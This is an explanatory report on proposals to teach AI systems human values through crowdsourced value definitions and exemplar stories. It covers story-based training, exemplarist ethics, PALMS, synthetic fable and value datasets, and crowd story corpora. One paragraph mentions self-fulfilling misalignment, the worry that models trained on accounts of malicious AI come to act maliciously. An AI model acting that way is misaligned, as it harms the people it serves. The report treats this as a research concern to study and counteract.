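# Crowdsourcing Values and Exemplar Stories from Diverse Groups for AI Alignment

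## What does it mean to crowdsource values and exemplar stories?

Crowdsourcing values and exemplar stories is a proposed way to teach an artificial intelligence (AI) system what people care about. Many people from different social and cultural groups each write a short definition of a value they hold and a short story in which someone acts on that value or fails to. Developers then train the system on these definitions and stories. The proposal is part of AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people want and stay within limits people would accept. The proposal draws on older research into machines that learn from stories and on a branch of moral philosophy which holds that people learn what is good from those they admire.

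In this report, a value is something a person holds important, such as honesty or hospitality. A value definition states the value in the contributor's own words and describes how a person should act on it in a given situation. A norm is a specific rule of conduct that a group expects its members to follow, such as taking off one's shoes at the door. Two households can both value respect for a host's home but have opposite norms about shoes. An exemplar story is a short narrative that illustrates a value through a particular case, so that a reader or a machine can learn the value from it. Crowdsourcing means gathering this material through an open or broad call to many people, paid or unpaid, rather than from a small team that a company might appoint.

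### Why stories

In *The Virtuous Machine*, Berberich and Diepold (2018) trace the worry behind alignment to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who wrote in 1960 that anyone who starts a machine too fast to interrupt should be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". The standard illustration is King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for. Specifying the right purpose is difficult, according to Berberich and Diepold, because human values are complex and people can hardly formulate them explicitly.

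Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, argues for using stories to teach computers human values. In *Computational Narrative Intelligence*, Riedl (2016) notes that humanity has no user manual that engineers could scan into a computer, and argues that writing one by hand is intractable for any domain as complex as the real world. Societies do have fiction, which shows characters acting on the values of the culture that tells it. Examples include fables, the tale of George Washington owning up to the cherry tree, and even a scene of somebody eating in a restaurant. Riedl calls the use of such material "machine enculturation", which means instilling norms, customs, values and etiquette in computers so that they relate to people more easily and avoid harming them.

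The argument rests on three features of stories. First, much of what people know about conduct is tacit, meaning they can apply it but not state it, and stories hold that knowledge in a form people can tell and follow without training. Second, stories show an act's circumstances and consequences, whereas a rule gives only the act. Third, stories can report what a character thinks. A camera can record a host putting a bowl on a table, but a written story can add that she did it because the guest looked hungry. Riedl and his colleague Brent Harrison hypothesized in the abstract of their 2016 paper that a system that understands stories can learn the values "tacitly held by the culture from which the stories originate". Georgia Tech's announcement of that work, *Using Stories to Teach Human Values to Artificial Agents* (2016), presented a system called Quixote that would learn acceptable conduct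 in this way.

Riedl acknowledges that stories are awkward material for teaching machines. Writers leave out what every reader knows, and stories worth telling are unusual almost by definition. A newspaper report of a bank robbery gives the details that set that robbery apart, so a machine that reads a thousand such reports may never learn what happens in most robberies. Stories also skip time, jump backwards and describe actions that a machine cannot perform. Crowdsourcing has an advantage over using existing stories because organizers can ask for typical stories about ordinary situations, at whatever level of detail is useful.

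Part of this argument is dated. In 2016 the problem was that machines had no acquaintance with human life, but today's language models are trained on an enormous amount of human writing. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, a researcher who has worked on AI safety, told Transformer in *No, alignment isn’t solved* that training on human data yields a system that understands human values "fairly innately now". If he is right, a model already has a concept of hospitality, and probably several versions of it. Its training still determines how it responds when a particular person turns down an offer of help. The case for new stories therefore now rests less on teaching a machine unfamiliar values than on deciding which values, and whose, guide its behaviour.

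Contributions need to come from many groups. *Decentralising LLM Alignment* (2025) argues that culture and context shape values so thoroughly that no method can align a model with human values in general. Every method aligns it with the values of a narrower set of people, whether or not its designers admit it. The model may then use demeaning words for people outside that set, stereotype them, or leave their side out of a historical account. A wide call for contributions includes more people's values but not everyone's, since some people will never see the call and others will not answer.

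### Learning from people one admires

The American philosopher Linda Zagzebski's theory of exemplarism develops the idea that a good example can teach what a definition cannot. In *Exemplarist Virtue Theory*, Zagzebski (2010) starts with people whom others admire and defines moral concepts, such as virtue, duty and a good life, by reference to those people.

This move borrows from the philosophy of language. Hilary Putnam and Saul Kripke argued in the 1970s that a word like "gold" gets its meaning by pointing to examples, so that gold is whatever is the same element as *that*. People talked successfully about gold for millennia before anybody knew its atomic structure. In *Moral exemplars in theory and practice*, Zagzebski (2013) treats goodness the same way. Good persons are "persons like that", and we pick them out through the emotion of admiration. We find out afterwards what makes them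 good, by observing them and telling stories about them.

Zagzebski's approach is attractive for crowdsourcing because a contributor who can't define generosity rigorously may still know a generous person and be able to describe what that person did. Zagzebski also regards narratives as the main way to teach morality to the young, and the main way people of any age change their moral sensibilities. She hopes for a moral vocabulary with "thinner" versions that work across cultures and "thicker" ones for use within a community. A collection of local stories under shared headings would come close to this.

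Relying on admiration is risky, though. Stueber (2023), in *Our Admiration for Exemplars and the Impartial Spectator Perspective*, notes that admiration for Hitler helped bring about the Second World War and the Holocaust. The theory has a safeguard, which Birondo (2017) describes in a review of Zagzebski's book *Exemplarist Moral Theory*. It counts as exemplars the people we admire "upon reflection". This helps only to the extent that people reflect, and an open call for short stories does not guarantee that they will reflect much. The method is still usable, but a project cannot treat a contributor's admiration as proof that the conduct was good, so somebody has to read the stories and consider whether it was.

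Berberich and Diepold, two engineers at the Technical University of Munich, applied the exemplar idea to machines in 2018. They build on Aristotle's view that practical wisdom, the ability to act well in the case at hand, comes only from experience of particular cases. A machine could get some of this experience by imitation. They suggest using inverse reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm observes an exemplar's behaviour and estimates the goal that would best explain it. A second round of training then teaches the machine to pursue that goal. As source material, they consider the Bible, reports about Muhammad and Plutarch's ancient biographies of famous Greeks and Romans. Every "cultural zone", they write, could democratically choose the exemplars for its machines.

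Berberich and Diepold then find fault with their own sources. The old texts are probably too few to learn from in this way, and they describe situations unlike those of today. A modern Plutarch would be needed, built for example by crowdsourcing records of how people behave in a set of standard situations. Berberich and Diepold concede that these contributors would be no better than people in general, but expect people to behave better than usual when they know they are being recorded. This is most of the present proposal, but it lacks the contributor's own account of why the act was right, which the machine would have to infer from the behaviour. A cultural zone is also a very large unit, and even neighbours who share a language and a religion can disagree about something as small as whether to press food on a visitor.

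### Why a definition and a story together

A definition alone does not specify how to apply a value. Someone told to "be generous to guests" still has to decide how generous to be, to which guests, and what to do when generosity starts to embarrass them. Zagzebski acknowledges that her own theory gives practical guidance only when combined with other parts of moral life, above all narratives. She says this guidance will be vague, but she prefers "a vague manual to the wrong manual".

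A story on its own has the opposite defect, because it leaves open which of its features matter. Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Ghosh (2018) ran into this problem in *Toward the Engineering of Virtuous Machines* when they translated Zagzebski's theory into formal logic. In their version, an agent sees another person do something, feels admiration, and then studies that person to learn their traits. The agent must learn a trait, which is a disposition to act in a certain way across many situations, rather than just copy the single act, and it must do so from a small number of observations.

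Their logic shows why this is hard. Let Ψ be the set of statements that describe what the agent observed. A generalisation of Ψ is a set of statements Φ from which one can derive everything in Ψ, or Φ ⊢ ⋀Ψ. Many different general rules meet this condition for the same few observations, and some of those rules are dreadful. A definition from the person who told the story rules out many of them.

Suppose two contributors each send in a complete record that names hospitality as a value. The contributors and their groups are invented and don't represent any real community.

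| | Record A | Record B |
|---|---|---|
| **Value** | Hospitality | Hospitality |
| **Definition** | Nobody should leave my house hungry. When a guest says no to food I keep offering, because the first no is only good manners. | A guest should feel free in my house. I offer food once, warmly, and when the guest says no I accept it and do not ask again. |
| **Story** | Tomas reached Mara's house after dark and said that he had already eaten. Mara saw him glance at the pot, so she put a bowl in front of him and said the soup would only go to waste. He refused again, and when she asked a third time he laughed and picked up the spoon. Mara did not touch her own supper until he had begun. | Ines asked Pavel to stay for supper, and he thanked her and said no. She wondered whether he was being shy, then decided that he knew his own mind. She put the plates away, poured them both some water, and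 they talked until the lamp burned low. At the door Pavel told her that hers was the one house where he never had to explain himself. |
| **Context** | A visit at home at mealtime, among people who treat a first refusal as politeness. The guest is not ill or fasting. | A visit at home at mealtime, among people who treat a refusal as a plain answer. The guest is not ill or fasting. |
| **Contributor's group** | Valley farmers (invented) | Harbour workers (invented) |

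A learner who saw only the story in Record A might conclude that refusals do not count, because Mara twice overrides what her guest tells her and everyone ends up happy. The definition rules this out by tying her persistence to hunger and to a convention about the first no. But the definition alone sets no upper limit on "I keep offering", so a host who took it literally might never stop. The story shows Mara pausing to look at Tomas, seeing him glance at the pot, and getting her answer at the third attempt. In Record B, the definition alone could pass for indifference, but the water and the long conversation in the story show that Ines is being kind.

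The two hosts want much the same thing, a guest who is at ease, but they follow different norms to get it. The record should include the context and the contributor's group, because otherwise a system receives opposite instructions under a single word. These details give it a chance to learn that the right response to a refusal depends on what refusing means to the person who refuses. The group label records where a contribution came from, but it should not stand in for a survey, since Mara's author is one valley farmer with no mandate from the rest. Moral Graph Elicitation, a related method, uses another format, storing a value as a list of what a person attends to when acting on it.

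### Where the stories would enter training

Developers build a large language model in stages, and the form a contribution must take depends on the stage. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a vast body of text. Midtraining comes late in the process and applies the same method to selected documents. In the experiments in *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice et al., 2026), it was the final 10% of the base model's training. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant. Tice and colleagues used two common techniques for this. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate sample answers, and direct preference optimisation makes preferred answers more likely and rejected ones less likely.

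Most efforts to involve the public in alignment have focused on post-training, where people usually express their views by choosing between two answers or giving a score on a scale. Efforts to collect principles let people say more but still produce short rules. Either format would lose most of Mara's story. A comparison, for example, could record that "offer again" is better than "accept the refusal", but it would leave out the glance at the pot. Midtraining doesn't require this compression because it uses running text. A project could include the story as the contributor wrote it, with the definition and the context above it.

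In 2026 a more ambitious version of the proposal was to invite very large numbers of people to write stories about how an AI assistant should behave in their own surroundings, moderate the submissions, and use them for midtraining. Part of the reasoning is that stories of decent assistants might counteract what researchers call self-fulfilling misalignment. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes this as the worry that agents trained on many accounts of malicious AI may come to behave accordingly. Tice and colleagues report that interventions in midtraining alone capture most of the benefit, and that the effects of pretraining last through post-training. This supports crowdsourcing the stories only indirectly, because OpenAI describes the documents on misalignment in that study as synthetic. The finding helps show when to train on such texts but leaves open whether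 a crowd would write better ones.

The proposal is also political because it could change who controls AI models. Anyone can download an open-weight model, whose developer has published its internal parameters, but few of the people who run one have had any say in how it behaves. People who take part in a large company's consultation may have some influence on its model, but they will never own it. Including community stories in an open model's training data would, in principle, let people both influence the model and own a copy.

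This version asks for stories about AI assistants instead of people like Mara and Ines. The valley farmer might write about an assistant that offers an old man help with a form, hears him decline, and gently asks once more. The harbour worker might write about one that takes him at his word and leaves the offer open. A model might not learn these lessons about assistants from the stories about Mara and Ines, and a project that collects only stories about people depends on the model doing so.

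*Pay people to create high quality alignment training data* (testingthewaters, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, urges AI companies to pay scholars, thinkers and moralists from different traditions to write out in detail how they would reason through hard cases. Like the proposal for mass authorship, it criticises machine-written training documents, which it considers less diverse and easy to recognise, but it asks for reasoning more than for narrative. All of this work is recent. *Alignment Pretraining Shows Promise*, an essay from the same online community, counts the paper by Tice and colleagues as only the third academic paper on its subject. The plan for mass authorship is newer still, and is so far a rough outline that combines two lines of research whose practitioners have mostly worked separately.

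## Why not leave the writing to experts or to language models?

To collect stories from a crowd, organisers have to find contributors, read what they send in and decide what to do when they disagree. A company could avoid much of this work by hiring expert authors, meaning professional writers, educators, ethicists or laboratory researchers who write about values as specialists. It could also have a language model produce synthetic stories at almost no cost. Both options have merits, and a project that ignored them would waste some of its contributors' time. Experts write well, but there are few of them and they tend to share a background. The weakness of models is less obvious because readers generally like their output.

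### Comics that teach manners

The American children's magazine *Highlights* has run the comic strip *Goofus & Gallant* since 1946. Goofus behaves badly and Gallant behaves well, and the magazine wants its readers to copy Gallant. Al Nahian, Tasrin and colleagues (2025) turned the strip into training data in *The Goofus & Gallant Story Corpus for Practical Value Alignment*. They collected 1,387 short texts from the 1995 to 2017 strips, 819 of them with the drawings. They replaced the boys' names with pronouns so that a model couldn't tell good behavior from bad by the name alone.

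The format suits machine learning. Nobody has to label the examples, because everything Gallant does counts as acceptable and everything Goofus does counts as unacceptable. The contrast also helps a learner identify which behavior matters. If two boys sit at the same table and only one of them grabs the last biscuit, grabbing it is probably the unacceptable part.

Al Nahian and colleagues argue that material written to teach, such as the *Goofus & Gallant* comics, has advantages over much larger collections. They say that web text carries the biases of the online communities it comes from, and that crowdsourced text has similar limits and is often written by non-experts. Each *Goofus & Gallant* strip teaches one particular lesson, so each example should give a clearer signal, which may make up for the small number of examples. This is plausible but untested. The team trained classifiers on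 the comics with some success, but did not compare them with the same classifiers trained on an equal number of crowd stories.

They acknowledge the drawbacks. Twenty-three years of a monthly feature yielded only about 60 texts a year. The labels are also coarse, because they mark each act only as right or wrong. In one text a boy says, "I think I broke your camera, Dad. I'm sorry". Breaking the camera was bad and admitting it was good, but a single label cannot record both. To add detail, the team used a model to search the comics for 54 values, from a list that other researchers had compiled with support from social science. The model found 27. It may have missed some, and a comic for young children hardly needs all 54, but half the list is modest coverage for two decades of professional work.

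The strip also teaches the manners of one country. An editor who wanted an episode about a guest turning down food would have to decide whether Mara, who offers her soup three times, is Gallant or Goofus. The valley farmers would call her Gallant, but the harbour workers would doubt it. A better writer could not solve this problem, because someone would still have to choose whom to hold up as the example.

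### Eighty answers

The best evidence for careful authorship comes from a 2021 experiment at OpenAI. In *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*, Solaiman and Dennison tested whether a very small set of hand-written texts could change the behaviour of GPT-3, then the company's language model. The experiment is dated, since GPT-3 mainly continued whatever text it received and developers have since built far more elaborate ways of tuning a model. The texts were also questions and answers, not stories. Still, few studies show so clearly how much a few good examples can change a model's behaviour.

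Solaiman and Dennison chose eight sensitive topics, including health, relationships, injustice and terrorism, and wrote down the position the model should take on each. They then wrote 80 questions. Seventy covered broad subjects such as history, science and government policy, and ten targeted topics on which GPT-3 had done badly, such as "What makes a person beautiful?" A professional writer composed answers of 40 to 340 words, working from the researchers' outlines for those ten. The resulting dataset was about 120 kilobytes, according to OpenAI's *Improving language model behavior by training on a curated dataset* (2021). GPT-3 had originally been trained on 570 gigabytes.

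The researchers tested three kinds of model on 40 new questions: the original GPT-3 in eight sizes, GPT-3 fine-tuned on the 80 answers, and a control fine-tuned on 100 passages from books and Wikipedia. They included the control to see whether any well-written text would have the same effect as the 80 answers. Each model answered each question three times. Three people then rated every answer from 1 to 5 for how well it matched the chosen position, without knowing which model it came from.

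The models trained on the 80 answers did best, and the gain was largest in the largest model. Its average rating on questions about human characteristics rose from 2.55 to 4.35, and on health from 3.20 to 4.56. On terrorism the rating hardly moved, from 3.26 to 3.47. Thirty-four of the 40 test questions had no close counterpart in the training set, so the model was not just repeating memorised answers. Solaiman and Dennison suspect that the 80 answers steered it towards similar text it had already seen in pretraining. Its scores on most standard tests of skills such as arithmetic and trivia stayed within 1% of the original model's.

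The ratings measure how closely the model's answers follow the chosen positions, not whether the positions were right or every answer was good. When a test question described a teacher abusing a child, the retrained model recognised the abuse and named people the child could tell, but it also told the child to be grateful for having a choice, advice that the researchers themselves call harmful.

PALMS also contains a little accidental evidence for hiring professionals. In a first attempt, one of the researchers wrote the sample answers herself. The model's output was substandard in the same way as her samples, and the researchers noticed that her samples tended to produce more biased answers. They did not investigate further, so this is an anecdote, but anyone planning to train a model on amateur writing has reason to take it seriously.

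Editing contributors' stories to a professional house style could also remove the details that made them worth collecting. The style guide for PALMS, for example, asked for "encyclopedic" answers, with no first person, personal anecdotes or feelings. Those rules are sensible for a reference work, but an editor following them would have cut the glance at the pot from Mara's story, and probably the soup too.

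The two researchers picked the values, working from US and international human rights law, described in a footnote as the lens they "felt able to model". OpenAI also mentions Western movements for equality, such as the US civil rights movement. Much of the outcome is hard to object to, since few people want a model that favours violence. The position on health is more contestable. It opposes non-conventional medicine, including traditional herbal medicine according to a footnote, as a scientific alternative to medical treatment. There are good medical reasons for this, but a community whose sick people go to a herbalist first might have put the point differently, and no such community had a say in the process.

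Solaiman and Dennison acknowledge that their positions reflect one cultural lens, and warn that deciding positions on behalf of large groups can marginalise minorities. They also think the same process could make a model support nearly any position. If 80 answers can change a model this much, it matters a great deal who chooses them. OpenAI listed whom to consult among the questions it had left open.

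### How many stories would experts have to write?

Experts could in principle write for many cultures, so it is worth estimating how much work that would be. The following sum is only an illustration. The 54 values come from the list that Al Nahian and colleagues used, and the other inputs are round guesses. Suppose a project wants three stories for each of ten everyday situations, for each value, from each of 40 groups:

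54 values × 40 groups × 10 situations × 3 stories = 64,800 stories

An expert author who finishes four stories a day would need 16,200 working days, or about 74 years at 220 working days a year. Other assumptions give very different totals.

| Change to the assumptions | Stories | Person-years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64,800 | 74 |
| 27 values instead of 54 | 32,400 | 37 |
| One story per situation instead of three | 21,600 | 25 |
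| 200 groups instead of 40 | 324,000 | 368 |
| A shared set of 1,620 stories, plus local stories for one case in ten | 8,100 | 9 |

The total is the product of the inputs, so doubling any one of them doubles the total. The number of groups is the hardest input to settle. Forty groups would leave out most of the world's languages, and language is itself a crude way to divide people.

The last row shows how a project could get by with far less. If groups agree about most situations, one shared set of stories can cover those, and local authors need to write only where their group would do something different. A project also needs fewer stories if the model generalises well from a few examples, as GPT-3 did in PALMS, or if the aim is only to correct a few known faults. A project meant to record how hospitality differs from one village to the next can't cut back in these ways, because it needs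 stories from each village.

A large AI company could afford 74 person-years of writing by hiring 74 authors for a year. Finding the right authors would be harder than paying them, because they would need inside knowledge of 40 groups. With one author per group, a single person would represent each group. If the company hired several people from every group, most of whom had never written professionally, it would be starting to crowdsource. The same 64,800 stories could come from 6,480 contributors who write ten each. At the experts' pace, each contributor would need no more than a few days, though their stories would probably need more checking.

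### Letting a model write

A language model removes almost all of the labour. Nadăș, Dioșan and colleagues (2026), in *TF1-EN-3M*, generated three million English fables for children aged four to seven at a total cost of about $406. At that rate, the 64,800 stories in the calculation above would cost less than nine dollars.

Each of their fables combines a character, a trait, a setting, a conflict, a resolution and a moral. The research team drew up 100 options for each of these six elements, which allows a trillion combinations. A program picked three million combinations at random, with some balancing, and sent each to a small open-weight model with an instruction to write a story of around 250 words using those elements. For example, a greedy fox in a dense forest loses its food to a trick and learns to share.

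The collection is less varied than its size suggests. It has three million fables but only 100 morals, so each moral has about 30,000 stories. The fables differ in wording, and a check of 440 found no near-duplicates, but the values all come from the team's list, just as the values in PALMS came from two researchers. Friendship appears in 83% of a sample of the fables and kindness in 62%. In the fables the team examined that mentioned stealing or deceit, the culprits always faced the consequences, which is poor preparation for a world where they often don't. Nadăș and colleagues acknowledge that the fables tend to follow worn templates, with talking animals and fairy-tale motifs, and do not cover the complexity of present-day moral dilemmas.

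We also know little about how good the individual fables are. To choose a generator, the team had three other language models score sample fables for grammar, creativity, moral clarity and faithfulness to the prompt. Their scores for single fables barely agreed, with agreement between 0.00 and 0.21 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The panel's ranking of the ten candidate generators was fairly close to that of a separate commercial model, so the scores were probably good enough for choosing a generator. But they are weak evidence of whether a particular fable teaches its moral well, and the team mentions only preliminary readings by people.

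Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues (2023) made a more careful attempt in *Value Kaleidoscope*. They selected 31,000 of the 1.3 million situations that users had typed into the demonstration of Delphi, an earlier system that passed moral judgement on everyday conduct. For each situation, GPT-4 listed relevant values, rights and duties, gave a reason for each, and marked whether each supported the act, opposed it or could go either way. For example, if someone lies to protect a friend's feelings, honesty opposes the lie and the friend's well-being supports it. The resulting collection, ValuePrism, has about 218,000 such entries.

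This is much better than a label of right or wrong because it shows the conflict. Three reviewers checked each entry in a tenth of the collection. All three marked the entry as good 91% of the time, and they all accepted the model's classification of the entry as supporting or opposing the act 87% of the time. Sorensen and colleagues say that this surpasses the usual quality of material from people. They also searched the collection for the 41 rights they had identified in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and found matches for all but one.

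The 91% figure shows that people accept what a model gives them. Most people who see "honesty" next to a white lie will agree that honesty is relevant, but we can't tell from their agreement what they would have thought of unprompted. The reviewers could also add anything missing, but they did so only 0.35% of the time. Perhaps very little was missing, but a long and sensible list may also have discouraged them from thinking of anything else, or the paid reviewers may have seen no reason to make the effort. In any case, a project should not expect to find the gaps in a machine-written list by showing it to people and asking what is missing.

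Sorensen and colleagues were concerned that the entries GPT-4 generated may reflect the values of the majority. They therefore recruited 613 people from varied backgrounds, making an effort to reach marginalised groups, and asked whether they agreed with the entries for 100 situations. They found no notable differences between groups, but all 613 people lived in the United States, and the study may have missed differences that do exist.

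Another of their results suggests that the values GPT-4 lists for a situation overlap only partly with those people consider important. They used ValuePrism to train a smaller model, which learned to predict what GPT-4 would list and scored how relevant a value was to a situation. They then asked 18 people about each of 700 entries and compared the share who found the value relevant with the model's score. The correlation was between 0.25 and 0.31, depending on the size of the model, where 1 would be a perfect match.

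### What synthetic stories leave out

To find out what is missing from synthetic stories, researchers have to give people and models the same task. In *Tales of Morality*, Rezapour, Jeoung and colleagues (2025) did this with 59 photographs from a database of images that people had rated for moral content. They paid crowd workers to write short fictional stories about the photographs, and kept 456 stories after removing weak ones. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, then wrote the same number of stories about each photograph from the same instructions.

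A person and GPT-4o each wrote a story about an election based on the same picture. In the person's story, Frank, who always goes on about the importance of voting, hurries to a special election for the board of his local moose lodge. Nobody else is there. He votes for the obvious winner and proudly lays his ballot beside the three others, which probably came from the board members. In GPT-4o's story, a small town gathers on election day. A widower votes with quiet determination, carrying his late wife's hopes for unity, and a first-time volunteer makes sure everything is fair. GPT-4o's story states its values more clearly, but the person's story is funnier. It also shows that people can take pride in civic duty even when it makes no difference, which GPT-4o's story misses.

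Rezapour and colleagues also sorted the stories by Moral Foundations Theory, which divides moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. People's stories were spread fairly evenly over the five, while GPT-4o's leaned heavily towards care. Giving GPT-4o the human writers' moral profiles, taken from a questionnaire, reduced this leaning only slightly. Care still dominated even when the researchers told GPT-4o to rate one foundation at 5 and all the others at 0. Tension in people's stories rose to a peak in the middle or later part and then eased, while in GPT-4o's it climbed steadily without a resolution. People also wrote with more negative emotion and referred more often to family, the past and the future.

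The study covered only one model and one language, and its moral measures depend on a dictionary of morally loaded words, so they may miss a story that shows loyalty without using such words. The comparison with the pictures was also mixed. On one of the two measures, people's stories matched the picture better when the researchers looked only at the most prominent foundation, with a similarity of 0.293 against 0.204 for GPT-4o, but GPT-4o was slightly ahead on the top three foundations, 0.634 to 0.604. GPT-4o kept returning to the same concern in its stories, though it had not misread the pictures.

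Wu and Piper (2026), in *Lessons Without Borders*, looked at culture more directly by comparing the lessons that people and models draw from a story. In Aesop's fable, for example, a hardworking ant refuses to share food with a grasshopper. One reader can conclude that hard work pays off, and another that those who have plenty should share. Wu and Piper took plot summaries of 14 novels, one from each of 14 countries with different main languages, and used software to translate each summary into all 14 languages. Three people per story and language wrote down a moral, which gave 588 morals. The researchers had replaced about 12% of the submissions because they looked too much like machine text, but putting those back did not change the main results.

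The morals that GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote for stories were closer in meaning to those of individual people than people's morals were to each other. Wu and Piper's explanation is that the models produce something like the centre of the human answers. If ten people stand scattered around a field, a person in the middle is nearer to most of them than they are to one another. This is an excellent result for anyone who wants a typical reading of a story.

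GPT-4o and Gemini gave more similar morals across languages than people did, even though the prompt asked them to answer as a native speaker from the country in question. For one story, GPT-4o's moral included the word "justice" in 12 of the 14 languages. Wu and Piper also classified the morals by a standard list of ten basic values. Security and benevolence, already common in people's morals, were even more common in both models' morals, while rarer values such as power, achievement and hedonism were less common. People's morals fitted none of the ten values more often than the models' did, though the size of the gap depended on which model assigned the labels: 35.9% against 2.6% with GPT-4o, and 4.8% against 0.1% with Gemini.

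This is weak evidence of cultural differences, because the morals people wrote differed only slightly by language. The average similarity was 0.42 between people writing in different languages and 0.011 higher between people writing in the same language, a difference that narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. With one novel per country and three people per version, the study could easily have missed finer patterns, but it suggests that much of the variety in a crowd comes from individuals, who disagree with people who share their language about as much as with people who don't. That would support using the cheaper option in the table, a shared set of stories, for much of the material. It would also count against hiring one expert per culture, since a single person cannot represent the variety within a group.

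GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash are old models, and newer ones may write with more range. But there is still reason to expect some flattening because, as Sorensen and colleagues point out, systems that learn from statistics fit averages by default, which washes out conflicts between values. Developers can use prompts or training to move a model away from the average, but only towards something they already know to ask for.

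The objection applies to synthetic stories as a source of values, but it is much weaker when the stories teach values that somebody has already chosen. The experiments in *Alignment Pretraining* changed how models behaved using synthetic documents. A project could take Mara's definition of hospitality, have a model write 500 more stories in which a host reads a guest's first refusal as politeness, and ask a few valley farmers to remove the ones they find unconvincing. The model shouldn't be expected to produce Mara's definition unprompted, or to identify which households she speaks for.

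### Readers often prefer the machine

Wu and Piper also asked readers to choose between pairs of morals for a story in their own language, and collected more than 2,100 choices. In every condition, readers preferred GPT-4o's morals to those written by people, even when the writer shared the reader's language and region and had read the same story. When both morals came from people, readers slightly preferred the one from their own region, but this preference was weaker than their preference for GPT-4o's morals. Wu and Piper suggest that fluency and polish may explain why readers preferred GPT-4o's morals, but they did not test this.

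People in 14 countries preferred the model's morals to their neighbours', perhaps because the model expressed what they think more clearly than they could themselves. Many contributors would welcome that help with putting a value into words. But the fault of the synthetic morals is that they are so alike, and readers could not see this because each judged one pair at a time. A reader in Brazil who picks GPT-4o's line about justice does not know that readers in eleven other languages are looking at much the same line.

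A crowdsourcing project that let readers vote on which stories to keep would run into this problem. The story about Frank and his moose lodge might well lose to the one about the widower who hopes for unity, and after enough rounds the collection could resemble what a model would have written for nine dollars. To avoid that, reviewers would need to check whether each story adds something new to the collection, and keep some that most readers would not have picked.

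## How have stories about right and wrong been collected from crowds?

Researchers have been collecting stories about everyday conduct from crowds since at least 2012. Most wanted to build a program that tells stories or to test how well a language model predicts people's moral judgements, and few set out to gather training material for an assistant. Their collections still show what people submit in response to a particular request. Some organisers prescribed the content of every sentence, while others left the format open enough to allow comic strips.

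### Many accounts of one situation

*Toward Autonomous Crowd-Powered Creation of Interactive Narratives* (Li, Lee-Urban and Riedl, 2012) introduced Scheherazade, a program that uses many people's accounts of the same situation to work out how it can unfold. Until then, writers of interactive stories had done this by hand. A related paper by Li, Lee-Urban and colleagues gives examples of the knowledge such a program needs: diners usually order drinks before food, and people at a cinema buy popcorn before they find their seats. Such facts are widely known but rarely written down, though they aren't moral lessons.

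The team bought its stories on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. According to *Procedural Content Generation via Machine Learning (PCGML)* (2017), a survey of machine-made game content, commissioning the stories let the team get simple language and keep every writer to one setting, such as a bank robbery or a date at the cinema. Riedl notes that some children's books similarly tell readers what to expect at the doctor's or on the first day of school, but most situations have no such book.

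Scheherazade builds a plot graph from these accounts. Each point in the graph is an event, and each arrow shows that one event comes before another. The graph also marks pairs of events that cannot both happen in one story. As an invented example, suppose ten people each describe picking up a prescription at a pharmacy. The arithmetic below is simpler than the real program's. Nine accounts are ordinary, but in the tenth, Leah collects her medicine, stops to feed the pharmacist's parrot, and pays on her way out.

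The program first identifies which sentences describe the same event. It reduces each sentence to its main verb, its main actor and the most important other noun, according to *A guided journey through non-interactive automatic story generation* (2021). This makes "Leah hands over her prescription" and "The customer gives the pharmacist a prescription" look similar. A clustering algorithm called OPTICS then groups sentences that have many close neighbours, and each group becomes one event. Leah's sentence about a parrot doesn't become an event because nobody else mentions one.

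The program next works out the order of events by counting, for each pair, how often one precedes the other. Nine of the ten accounts put paying before taking the medicine, a share of 0.9. The researchers set the threshold for order at 0.75 in one of their graphs of a bank robbery. With the same threshold here, the program would draw an arrow from paying to taking the medicine, and the other nine customers would outvote Leah. If the accounts had split six to four, neither order would have reached the threshold, and the graph would have allowed both.

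The last step is to find events that exclude each other. Suppose five of the customers walk to the pharmacy, the other five drive, and nobody does both. The program can detect this with mutual information, which measures how much you learn about one event by knowing whether the other happened:

I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) · log₂ [ p(x,y) / (p(x) · p(y)) ]

Here X is whether an account includes walking and Y is whether it includes driving. Only two combinations occur, walking without driving and driving without walking, each with a probability of 0.5. If the two events were independent, each combination would have a probability of 0.25. The sum is therefore 2 × 0.5 × log₂(0.5 / 0.25) = 1 bit, the highest possible value for two yes-or-no events. Two events that always occur together can also score 1 bit, so the program has to check that these two occur in separate accounts before it puts a fork in the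 graph.

The program tells a new story by following a permitted path through the graph. *Story Generation with Crowdsourced Plot Graphs* (Li, Lee-Urban and colleagues, 2013) reports that its stories were about as good as simple ones by untrained people. Today's language models write far better stories, so Scheherazade matters now mainly as a way of collecting and combining accounts. Georgia Tech's Quixote system later used the same kind of crowd stories to guide an agent's behaviour.

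Scheherazade's crowd described what people usually do, and nobody asked them whether it was right. Letting the majority outvote a stray detail like the parrot is sensible, but it is risky for values. If nine harbour workers and one valley farmer described a guest at supper, Mara's third offer of soup would be dropped just as the parrot was. With five accounts from each group, the graph would keep both customs as separate branches but would not show which group follows which. A project could avoid this by building a separate graph for each group, if it had asked contributors which group they belonged to.

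### A form with seven sentences

Emelin, Le Bras and colleagues (2020), in *Moral Stories*, wanted stories in which the moral choice was explicit, so they gave Mechanical Turk workers a form to fill in. Each worker picked a norm from two or three on offer and wrote six sentences around it. The norms came from an earlier collection, Social-Chem-101, from which the researchers took only norms that were neither controversial nor neutral. One of the finished stories goes like this, in paraphrase:

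| Part of the form | Content |
|---|---|
| **Norm** | Be respectful of other people at work. |
| **Situation** | It is lunchtime in an open-plan office where James sits close to his colleagues. |
| **Intention** | James wants to eat at his desk while he finishes a project. |
| **Moral action** | He goes out and buys a salad. |
| **Moral consequence** | Everybody gets their work done without much disruption. |
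| **Immoral action** | He goes out and buys a curry from an Indian takeaway. |
| **Immoral consequence** | The smell annoys his colleagues and distracts them. |

The worker followed the instructions well. Both actions get James his lunch, only one breaks the norm, and the consequences are believable. But a model trained on this story would learn that bringing a curry to the office is immoral, which would surprise people in many offices. Of the contributors, 98.5% lived in the United States. Many people would probably agree with the norm itself, and the local judgement entered only when the worker had to think of a way to break it.

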